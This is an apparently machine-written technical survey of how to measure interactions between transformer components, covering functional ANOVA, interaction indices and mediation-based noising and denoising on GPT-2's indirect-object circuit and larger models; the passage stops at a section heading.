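
Nothing stops the analyst from subtracting 2x₁ from f₁ and adding it to f₁₂. The outputs stay the same, but the interpretation changes. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give a one-line example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The variable x₁ by itself raises the output in the left formula but lowers it in the right one, where a different interaction term makes up for the decrease.

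On/off components have the same problem. Let xᵢ = 1 if the analyst keeps component i and 0 if the analyst ablates it. The AND of two components can be written as x₁x₂, a pure interaction with no separate effects, or as x₁ + x₂ − OR(x₁, x₂), in which each component adds 1 by itself and the OR term subtracts 1 if either is kept. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents four models of this kind with identical outputs and contradictory interpretations.

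Their remedy, purification, leaves in the interaction only what the separate effects cannot express. Take the interaction table for AND, which has a 1 where both components are on and a 0 in the other three cells, and treat the four cells as equally likely. The row for x₁ = 1 has an average of 0.5, so 0.5 moves out of that row and into the effect of x₁. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and these amounts move into the effect of x₂. The interaction that remains is +0.25 where the components are in the same state and −0.25 where they differ. Finally, the average of x₁'s effect moves into the constant. The same steps work for OR:

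| | Constant | Effect of each component | Interaction, same state | Interaction, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | +0.25 if on, −0.25 if off | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | +0.25 if on, −0.25 if off | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Lengerich and colleagues describe the interactions of AND and OR as a centred XOR, a function that is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they are equal. They call the two interactions identical, but only the shape and size match. In their formulas, the coefficient is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR. The sign separates synergy from redundancy, and it is consistent with the pair differences of +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

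Purification can change what a researcher concludes. Lengerich and colleagues reanalysed a simulation study in which random forests, a type of decision-tree model, had seemed poor at finding interactions between genetic variants. One simulated outcome was x₁x₂ and another, labelled "synergistic", was x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After purification, both have interactions of the same strength, but the separate effects in the synergistic one are three times as large. The forests mostly found interactions between variables that also had strong separate effects. Lengerich and colleagues also examined a model of Californian house prices, in which the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until it was purified.

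### Functional ANOVA

Purification computes what statisticians call the functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance. It splits a function of n variables into

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

with one term for every set of variables. Besides the function, it needs a distribution over the inputs. If the variables are independent under that distribution, one condition makes the split unique: averaging any term over any one of its own variables must give zero. The constant f₀ is then the mean output, and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average output at a given xᵢ minus that mean. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output at a given xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. The terms are also uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of F, and an analyst can say what share of the variation comes from interactions.

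This explains where Park and colleagues' two formulas come from. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with means μ₁ and μ₂, the effect of x₁ has slope 1 + μ₂. The formula on the left is the functional ANOVA when both means are 0, and the formula on the right is, apart from constants, the functional ANOVA when x₁ has mean 0 and x₂ has mean −2. Two analysts may therefore disagree about whether x₁ raises the output by itself only because they assume different means for x₂.

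The distribution matters for real data as well. Lengerich and colleagues purified models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a uniform distribution, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is involved in many of the models' interactions, and its risk curve near 50 changed with the distribution. They recommend using the data's true distribution, but note that analysts seldom know it.

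This kind of rearrangement doesn't change the pair difference, v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). Any amount that belongs to one component alone appears in it once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. However one writes the AND gate, its interaction term has a pair difference of +1. For ablation studies, the statisticians' argument must therefore be about which states of a component the analyst compares and how much weight each context gets, not about whether the pair difference itself is arbitrary.

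### Three ways to average out a variable

A functional ANOVA needs F_S(x), the average output when the variables in S have their actual values and something else replaces the rest. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- The baseline version sets the other variables to fixed values b.
- The marginal version draws the other variables together from their usual distribution, regardless of the values in S.
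- The conditional version draws them only from cases in which the variables in S have their actual values, so that F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

In all three, the interaction of two variables is F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂ + F∅, which is the formula for the dividend of a pair with F_S in place of v(S). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a set S of any size, if v(S) is F_S at a particular input, the dividend of S equals the functional ANOVA term f_S at that input. So even a dividend computed from a single baseline is a functional ANOVA term, for the distribution that puts all its probability on that baseline. The interaction indices are weighted sums of dividends, so the analyst separately chooses a distribution, which determines the dividends, and an index, which determines how much of each dividend goes to a pair.

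The three versions can disagree badly when the inputs are correlated. Fumagalli and colleagues work out the case of two normally distributed variables. With means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, their formulas reduce to these interaction terms:

| Function | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −ρ(x₁ + x₂) |
| x₁x₂ | (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) | x₁x₂ + ρ | x₁x₂ + ρ − ρ(x₁² + x₂²) |

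Suppose both variables are 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the baseline is zero. The product then has an interaction of 1 in the baseline version, 1.5 in the marginal version and 0.5 in the conditional version. The sum has no interaction in the baseline and marginal versions, as expected of a function that only adds two numbers, but it has an interaction of −1 in the conditional version. Knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.5, so x₁ contributes 1.5 rather than 1 in the conditional version. x₂ also contributes 1.5 for the same reason, and the interaction of −1 brings the total to 2.

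The redundancy behind this −1 is in the data, where each variable carries information about the other, but a reader would attribute it to the function, which uses both in full. Fumagalli and colleagues also ran a simulation with four variables, one of which had no role in the target function. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave this variable a separate effect as large as those of the others. This result is reasonable if the aim is to know what an observer could infer about the output from part of the input. But the conditional version is a poor guide to how a network works, because two heads that tend to be active on the same prompts would appear to interact even if the network only added their outputs.

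### What the work on dependent inputs proves

Correlated variables don't have to produce this result. Since the 1990s, statisticians have had a stricter condition for dependent variables, called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own variables. The function x₁ + x₂ meets this condition as written, with an interaction of zero. Two methods, both called functional ANOVA, therefore give interactions of 0 and −1 for the same function and distribution, so the analyst must specify the condition as well as the distribution.

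Earlier work had proved that hierarchical orthogonality gives a unique decomposition under suitable assumptions, but nobody had an explicit formula for dependent inputs in general. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives one for variables with finitely many values, building every function from simple ones. For on/off variables, the simple function for a set of variables is +1 if an even number of them are on and −1 if an odd number are, divided by the probability of that on/off pattern. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous variables on a bounded range, with polynomials in place of the signs and the probability density in place of the probability. It assumes that the density is bounded and nowhere close to zero.

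These theorems don't determine the distribution, because the formula takes its probabilities as inputs. A different distribution gives a different decomposition, which is unique for that distribution.

For categorical variables, uniqueness also requires that every combination can occur. The categorical paper gives an example with two on/off variables that are never on at the same time. Separate effects can reproduce any function on the three remaining combinations, so the data don't determine the interaction. Similarly, ablation studies that remove one head at a time measure the intact model and each single ablation but never the model with both heads off, so their results are compatible with any pair difference.

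### Masks and activation values

For transformer components, the distribution can be over masks or over activation values. A mask lists which components are on and which are off. The analyst sets the mask and can make its entries independent, whereas the activation values depend on the prompts.

Masks are the simpler case. Take two components with pair difference Δ, and let p₁₁, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₀₀ be the probabilities of keeping both, only the first, only the second and neither. If all four are positive, the on/off building block has a different size but a known sign at each mask, and its pair difference must equal Δ. This fixes the interaction when both components are on:

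f₁₂(1, 1) = Δ · (1/p₁₁) / (1/p₁₁ + 1/p₁₀ + 1/p₀₁ + 1/p₀₀)

With uniform masks, all four probabilities are 1/4 and the interaction is Δ/4, which is the 0.25 in the table for AND. If the analyst first draws how many components to keep, as the Shapley value does, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the interaction is Δ/6. If the analyst keeps each component independently with probability 0.9, the interaction is only Δ/100, simply because the intact model is the most common case in the sample.

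But the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. For a pool of two components, the distribution over masks can therefore shrink the interaction but never reverse its sign, and dividing by the fraction recovers Δ. With a third component, the sign can change. If the analyst keeps every component independently with probability x, the interaction of a pair with both components on is (1 − x)² times the expected pair difference. When any two of three components are enough, the expected pair difference is 1 − 2x. The interaction is then +0.28 for x = 0.25, zero for x = 0.5 and −0.03 for x = 0.75, so the choice of x determines whether the pair counts as synergistic or redundant.

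With activation values, the choice of replacement can change the sign even when there are only two components. If the output is the product of two activations that are both 1 on the current prompt, the pair difference is (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the replacement values. It is +1 if both replacements are 0, and −1 if b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 0.

Lengerich and colleagues' advice to use the true distribution makes sense for activations, because an analyst can sample the activations a model produces when it reads ordinary text. (Activations are not free inputs like the columns of a data table, though, since a component recomputes its output when earlier ones change.) The advice doesn't work for masks, because a deployed model always has all its components on. If that is the true distribution, masks never vary, and the data leave the interactions undetermined.

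### Uniform masks and the Fourier transform

Researchers who need a distribution over masks often choose the uniform one, which keeps each component with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The functional ANOVA then becomes the Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all T ⊆ N

Each coefficient F(T) is the average of v(S) · (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all masks S. The sign is positive if S contains an even number of the components in T, and negative if it contains an odd number. For a pair, this average groups the outputs into pair differences, one for each context, so F({i, j}) = B(i, j)/4, where B is the Banzhaf interaction index. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that the Banzhaf interaction index of a set T is (−2)^|T| F(T).

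These coefficients have an advantage over Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor scores: they don't depend on the maximum order. The terms are uncorrelated under uniform masks, so adding triples to a least-squares fit leaves the pair coefficients unchanged.

Kang and colleagues also used several indices to predict the output of a small Llama model after random removals of sentences from its input. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with maximum order two scored 0.63, while Faith-Shap with the same maximum order scored −19.14. The test used uniform masks, for which Faith-Banzhaf is by definition the best possible fit, whereas Faith-Shap gives more weight to inputs with almost everything or almost nothing removed. Estimation error may also have lowered Faith-Shap's score. The gap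 is therefore better evidence that the choice of distribution matters than that one index is better than the other.

### Attention heads in Llama

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, applied the Fourier transform to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers separately, as groups of 96 heads. For each group, they drew 5,000 masks uniformly at random and set the output of every ablated head to zero. They then scaled up the remaining heads' output in each layer, so that a layer with half its heads had its output doubled. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

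Five thousand masks are a tiny fraction of the 2⁹⁶ possible ones, so the Fourier coefficients have to be computed from a simpler model. Butler and colleagues fitted boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, and computed the trees' coefficients exactly. The method relies on large interactions usually coming with large effects of their smaller subsets, a pattern they had found among input features in other tasks. Trees learn such patterns well, but in simulations without this hierarchy the trees did worse. Collecting the data for one group of layers took about two and a half hours on a single GPU.

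They tested the result by pruning, which removes heads permanently. They used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep for a given number of remaining heads. At every level of pruning tested, the resulting models were more accurate on held-out questions than models pruned with a linear fit that ignores interactions, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. The interactions therefore carry information about the model that the heads' separate effects do not, at least for this way of removing heads.

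Butler and colleagues then compared the groups by summing the squared coefficients in each, which measures how much each type of term contributes to the variance when masks are uniform. Interactions contributed more in deeper layers, and the increase was largest for interactions between heads in the same layer.

This finding calls for caution. Almost every uniform mask on 96 heads keeps between 33 and 63 of them, so the coefficients describe a model that has lost about half its heads in three layers, which may behave quite differently from the intact one. The scaling step also makes heads in the same layer interact by construction, because the factor that multiplies one head's output depends on how many of its neighbours remain. Since the scaling is the same in every layer, it doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth, but some of the within-layer interaction must come from it. Squaring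 the coefficients also removes their signs, so the increase could be synergy, redundancy or a mixture. SPEX gives a conversion that recovers the signs correctly. The table in ProxySPEX gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T) for sets of every size, which is correct for single components but would swap synergy and redundancy for pairs.

### The axiomatists' reply

Someone who trusts the axioms can accept nearly all of this and deny that it is an objection. The interaction is unique once the analyst states a distribution and a condition such as hierarchical orthogonality, provided every combination can occur, and nobody claimed it was unique without a value function. Gevaert and Saeys support this reply by proving that every valid way of splitting a function into such terms corresponds to some rule for removing variables. An analyst who has decided how to ablate a component has therefore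 already made the choice that the statisticians say is missing.

The axioms give a reason to choose one distribution over masks rather than another, which the advice to copy the true distribution does not. For example, an analyst who wants scores that satisfy the efficiency axiom has a reason to prefer Faith-Shap's weights to uniform ones.

But the reply fails for activations, because the axioms hold equally well for every replacement value. The choice between values has to depend on what the researcher wants to know, and here the statisticians are right that an interaction score is incomplete without a stated distribution.

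Both sides can agree that a claim of no interaction between two heads can be true of a model without specifying a distribution. If the pair difference of two components is zero in every context and for every replacement value, the baseline and marginal versions give an interaction of zero under any distribution. So does hierarchical orthogonality, as long as every combination can occur. Only the conditional version can give a nonzero interaction, because it counts correlations in the data as interactions. A claim that two heads interact strongly still has to specify a distribution.

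## The case that interactions are real causal effects inside the model

An interaction score depends on axioms and distributions when an analyst averages over many contexts or activations. An analyst who fixes one normal prompt, one altered prompt and one component has nothing to average. The component's activation can come from either prompt, and the rest of the model can run on either prompt, so there are four possible runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues base their account of interactions on these four runs, so they need no rule for sharing credit fairly among components.

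The account comes from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how much of a drug's protection against strokes comes from lower blood pressure. An exact answer would require a patient who takes the drug but has the blood pressure they would have had without it. No such patient exists, so epidemiologists rely on assumptions. In a transformer, a researcher can create the equivalent condition by overwriting an activation and running the model.

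### Four runs of the model

Let a be the normal prompt, a′ the altered prompt, M the component and Y the measured output. M(a) and M(a′) are the component's activations on the two prompts.

| Run | Prompt | Activation of M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | a | M(a) | Y(a) |
| Noising | a | M(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoising | a′ | M(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Altered | a′ | M(a′) | Y(a′) |

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what noising destroys, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is what denoising restores:

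NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both measure the effect of switching M from its altered to its normal activation. The natural effect measures it while the rest of the model runs on the normal prompt, and the pure effect while the rest runs on the altered one. Their difference is the mediated interaction, INT:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

This is a pair difference in which one unit is M and the other is everything else combined. A positive INT therefore means synergy, and with only two units every interaction index gives the same score.

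Noising is the usual way to measure a component's importance. Since NIE = PIE + INT, a noising score always includes the interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda explained the gap between noising and denoising with AND and OR gates, but the identity holds for any function.

But INT doesn't identify which partners M interacts with. Suppose "everything else" consists of two parts, and producing the output takes any two of the three (M and the two parts). INT is then 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, because M's interactions of +1 with one part and −1 with the other cancel. Which part gets the +1 depends on which one switches to the normal prompt first. Dividing INT among M's partners therefore raises the same problem of many contexts that the interaction indices were designed to solve.

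### INT as curvature

The four outputs can also be written in terms of the residual stream at the point where M writes to it. Let z′ be the stream in the altered run, δ_M the change in M's activation between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything else in the stream at that point. Let Ψ be the function that the later layers compute from the stream to the output. Then

INT = Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_M) + Ψ(z′)

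The four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The first two terms give the effect of moving along δ_M on one side of it, and the last two subtract the effect of the same move on the opposite side. INT is therefore the amount by which the slope along δ_M changes as the stream moves along δ_B, added up over the whole parallelogram. In calculus, the change in a slope is a second derivative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues integrate twice and get

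INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

Suppose a later head multiplies two numbers in the stream, so that Ψ(z) = z₁z₂, and both are 0 in the altered run. M raises z₁ by 2, and everything else raises z₂ by 3. Neither change alone affects the output, but together they raise it to 6. The curvature between z₁ and z₂ is 1 everywhere, so the formula also gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. If M raised z₁ by only 1, INT would be 3.

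INT is always zero in two cases. In the first, either M or everything else is the same on both prompts, so one side of the parallelogram has length zero. In the second, the effects of the two changes are additive everywhere on the parallelogram. This is always true if Ψ is affine there, but it can also be true if Ψ is curved. For example, changes in z₁ and z₂ don't interact in z₁² + z₂². INT can also be zero because positive and negative curvature cancel, as in the example where two of three parts are enough.

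A researcher who finds no interaction may have picked an altered prompt that hardly changes the component. On IOI (the indirect object task), a milder alteration makes most of the interactions disappear. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads gradually from one activation to the other, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, becoming more negative for the name mover L9H9 and more positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6. The sign was thus more stable than the size, which depends on how far the experiment moves the head.

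### Ablating several components

Let Y(C) be the output on the normal prompt when the researcher replaces the activations of all components in a set C with those from the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect splits exactly into

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the components in C, and the second over all subsets T of C with at least two members. The term xINT(T) is called a cross-interaction. For two components it is

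xINT(i, j) = Y({i}) + Y({j}) − Y({i, j}) − Y(∅)

The interaction score of two components is the damage from ablating both minus the damage from ablating each separately. For a larger set, the score is the damage from ablating the whole set minus the scores of all its smaller subsets, so the theorem is true by definition. Each natural effect can be split into a pure indirect effect (PIE) and an interaction term (INT).

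The sets in this formula contain the ablated components, whereas v(S) lists the kept ones. If N is the whole pool, then Y(∅) = v(N), Y({i}) = v(N ∖ {i}), and so on. Substituting gives

xINT(i, j) = −Δᵢⱼ(N ∖ {i, j})

The cross-interaction (xINT) of a pair is minus the pair difference with every other component kept. For a pair, a negative xINT means synergy, as does a positive INT. The sign alternates with the size of the set, so xINT equals the corresponding difference in v for three components and minus that difference for four.

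The interaction scores in the theorem therefore depend on the model state from which effects are measured. In the three-way AND, starting from the intact model gives each component a natural effect of 1, each pair a cross-interaction of −1, and the triple an interaction of +1. These sum to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The dividends start from the fully ablated model and assign the whole effect of 1 to the triple. Both decompositions are exact, but only the first gives the pairs nonzero interactions.

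The mediation formulas don't require starting from the intact model. That choice is sensible when the purpose of a study is to learn what would happen if parts of a working model failed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which sets out what patching experiments can establish, points out that any claim that a component is necessary has to specify what stays fixed.

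The ranking of two groups of components can reverse depending on which other components are held fixed. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured the natural effects of two groups of IOI heads, the name movers and their backups. When later components were free to respond, the backups had the larger effect (0.74 against 0.14). When the researchers held varying sets of later components at their normal activations, so that these could not compensate, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). All four numbers are averages over real runs of the same model. On the causal view, each is a true effect of some intervention, but that does not establish that one of them is the true importance of the name movers.

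### What the GPT-2 measurements found

The main experiment tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of normal and three-name IOI prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied noising and denoising to every head and averaged the change in the logit difference. The table gives the range within each of the groups that Wang and colleagues identified four years earlier.

| Group | Pure effect (denoising) | INT | Natural effect (noising) |
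|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Backup name movers | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.37 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| Negative name movers | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |
| S-inhibition heads | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Duplicate-token heads | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
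| Previous-token heads | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |

L9H9 is the clearest case of redundancy. Switching from the altered to the normal prompt has a total effect of 3.68. L9H9 by itself achieves 2.575 of this, and everything except L9H9 achieves 3.39. The second figure is the total minus L9H9's natural effect of 0.294. Together they add up to 5.96, and the excess over the total is the redundancy, which gives an INT of −2.281. No single backup head explains much of it, since the largest redundancy between L9H9 and a backup, measured with all the other heads kept, is only 0.146.

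L8H6 shows the opposite pattern. Its pure effect is −0.021, its INT is 1.236 and its natural effect is 1.214, so it ranks first of 144 heads by noising but 133rd by denoising. This is probably because L8H6 is an S-inhibition head, and its signal has nothing to act on in a prompt without "John" and "Mary". L9H9 doesn't have this problem because its activation already carries the answer, "Mary".

Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The 26 heads with the highest natural effects include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads. The seven missing heads include four of the eight backups and the name mover L9H6, which ranks 142nd because ablating it in the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.473. L9H6 ranks second by pure effect. The top 26 heads by pure effect include all three name movers and seven of the eight backups, but only 14 circuit heads in total. They leave out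 L8H6, both previous-token heads, all three duplicate-token heads and three of the four induction heads. Together the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other three are the two negative name movers and the backup L11H2. These heads lower the logit difference in both experiments, so any ranking that puts the most helpful heads first will put them near the bottom.

The pair results come from noising alone, including the synergy in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head earlier in the chain that supplies it. If the earlier head is already ablated, ablating the S-inhibition head does less further damage, so ablating both reduces performance by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Every 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and the strongest synergy is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. This is a success for the method, since Wang and colleagues had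 established the chain without these scores. However, the 36 results are not independent, because the pairs are drawn from only 13 heads and use the same prompts.

All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have negative pair differences, from −0.112 to −0.630. A plausible explanation is that S-inhibition turns both the name movers and the negative name movers towards "Mary", which helps in the first case and hurts in the second. The negative name movers, when present, would then cancel part of the benefit of S-inhibition. These pairs count as redundant under the score, but the heads do not replace each other, so "opposed" would be a better word.

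### Why ablating every head does less damage

Ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than the drop of about 4.75 from ablating only the 26 circuit heads. This looks impossible if ablation only removes useful parts.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so ablating all of them gives the last position exactly what it would have received in the altered run. The output is then the altered run's output, which is why the 3.68 equals the total effect. But if a researcher ablates only the circuit, the other 118 heads still process a sentence in which "John" occurs twice, and their combined effect is 3.68 − 4.75 = −1.07. Without the circuit, the model is worse at choosing "Mary" over "John" than it would be on a prompt with neither name. The remaining heads probably push the output toward the repeated name once S-inhibition is gone, though the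 total doesn't show which of them do so.

The natural effects of the 26 circuit heads aren't additive either. They sum to 5.66, so on these figures the cross-interactions among the heads total about −0.9. Synergy along the chain outweighs redundancy among the name movers when the starting point is the intact model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a separate study of the same task, found strong redundancy among the name movers and their backups. Ablating all eleven heads lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Ablating only the three name movers lowered it by 0.28. The effects of ablating random sets of eleven heads were approximately additive, which suggests that the excess comes from these particular heads and not from the number of heads ablated.

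### Compiled programs mostly lack interactions

To test a method for finding circuits, researchers want a model whose circuit is already known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a naturally trained transformer. Researchers can instead use Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so they know what each component does.

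Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was negligible in 99 of 129 compiled Tracr programs. The curvature formula suggests why. Compiled models are piecewise affine, meaning their functions consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. A component has no interaction when all four runs stay on one piece, but it can have one when the runs fall on different pieces. For example, the neuron max(0, a + b − 1) has only two flat pieces but computes an AND.

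So for 99 of these programs, noising and denoising give nearly the same scores, and a method that ignores how a component depends on the rest of the model does almost as well as one that accounts for it. A high score on those 99 is no evidence that the method could find GPT-2's backup heads. The other 30 programs would be a better test.

The result may not apply to every benchmark that starts from Tracr. InterpBench uses the compiled program only as a template and trains a new transformer to carry out the same steps. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which builds a test of 84 circuits on InterpBench, explains that this training brings weights and activations closer to those of ordinary models. That could reintroduce interactions, but the training also penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit, which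 probably discourages the kind of backup heads that cause problems in GPT-2. A benchmark could report INT for each of its models, which would require four runs per component and prompt pair.

### Diagnostic or nuisance?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should not try to eliminate INT, because its size and sign are useful diagnostics. The argument about size is sound. A large INT means that noising and denoising give different results for a component, so a researcher who reports only one leaves out something important. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of what heads do, and it would hold in any model.

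The argument about sign is weaker than it looks in the table. INT is negative for all three name movers and positive for all 13 S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. But most of those 13 heads have pure effects close to zero, so their INT nearly equals their natural effect, and its positive sign adds little beyond the fact that ablating the head does damage. The sign is more informative for the name movers, whose natural effects are small or even negative despite their large pure effects.

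Interpreting the sign of INT also requires knowing whether the head helps or does harm. For a helpful head, a positive INT means that the rest of the model amplifies its effect, but for a harmful head it can mean that the rest dampens it. The negative name mover L10H7, for example, has an INT of +0.365 because it does less harm in the normal run than in the altered one (−1.249 against −1.614). Five of the backup heads have a negative INT and three do not, and the sign doesn't predict which of them respond when the name movers are removed.

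Averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect. The published confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of INT is about 1.1 for L9H9, whose mean INT is −2.28, and about 1.0 for L8H6, whose mean is 1.24. INT for L9H9 therefore probably has the same sign on nearly all prompts, while the sign for L8H6 may well reverse on a noticeable minority of them. So although the four-run definition needs no distribution, a claim about a head's average INT depends on a distribution over prompts.

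Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the IOI results owe much to favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues had already found the groups by ablating many combinations of heads, and had designed the altered prompts to expose the model's detection of repeated names. INT values would be hard to interpret in a model without such clear groups.

Their second case study is a harder test because nobody had measured the pairs before. It uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Earlier work had described the first few MLP layers as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A chain predicts synergy, and four of the six pairs among MLPs 0 to 3 show it, with pair differences from +0.039 to +0.391. MLP2 is redundant with both MLP1 (−0.216) and MLP3 (−0.134). Ablating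 MLP1 lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects. The redundancy with MLP3 is the more interesting result because the chain alone predicts the opposite sign. It led to a new hypothesis about the model, which still needs the kind of follow-up that Wang and colleagues did for IOI.

### Evidence from larger models

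Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide the best support from larger models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that backup behaviour is a fixed coupling already at work in the intact model. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation (a dose λ of 1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to their activation on the opposite statement (−1). At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

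Each unit's contribution followed a straight line in the dose λ, E = own + γλ. Moving the core neurons from 1 to λ changes a unit's contribution by γ(1 − λ) in magnitude, so the size of the interaction depends on the dose, while its sign depends only on γ. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with R² values from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

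Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of γ from the weights alone. The better a unit's input weights aligned with what the core neurons write, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. An interaction that can be predicted without ablation is hard to dismiss as an artifact of ablation. But the alignment predicts a unit's ordinary contribution to the verdict about as well as it predicts the size of γ, so this evidence is not very specific to interactions. The alignment also doesn't predict the sign of γ. The researchers chose units with recognisable words about truth or falsity in their outputs, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical.

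Other results are less favourable. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) ablated groups of heads and fitted their effects with and without interaction terms. Adding the interactions raised R² only from 0.572 to 0.578, so the groups hardly interact with each other. Heads within a group may still interact, because the regression treats each group as one unit. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs of individual neurons, 184 in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. On each prompt, it compared the sum of the pair interactions with the amount that single-neuron effects did not explain. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, and the study concludes that the interactions are noise rather than a coherent correction.

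Two smaller results point the other way. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched whole attention layers on 71 prompt pairs and found that noising effects were much larger than denoising effects for the most important layers, which implies a positive INT. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured non-negligible interactions between a head and an MLP in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only in three cases.

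Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ran a more practical test in their follow-up. Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, ranks heads by ablating whole sets of them, which lets it detect interactions that single ablations miss. They compared it with a ranking by the natural effect of each head on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One measure was how much task performance fell when the top-ranked heads were ablated, and another was how much remained when only those heads were kept. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on the first measure and 0.59 on the second, where 1 is the best possible score, compared with 0.64 and 0.59 for the single-head ranking. Tuning JuntaLearner separately for each task raised its scores only to 0.67 and 0.61. By the researchers' estimate, training on sets improved on training the same algorithm on single heads in all three models,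 so the interactions carry some usable information. But a researcher who only wants to know which heads matter most loses little by ignoring them.

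## The case that one signed number per pair is not enough

Approaches based on axioms, distributions and interventions give different interaction scores, but all three usually produce one signed number per pair. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argue that this format is the real mistake. Two components can support each other in one context and duplicate each other in another, and a single number gives only the net effect. For example, when any two of three components are enough to produce an output, the two effects cancel and several indices give 0. Aghilar and colleagues would report the two effects separately.

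### Lowest, highest and stand-alone gains
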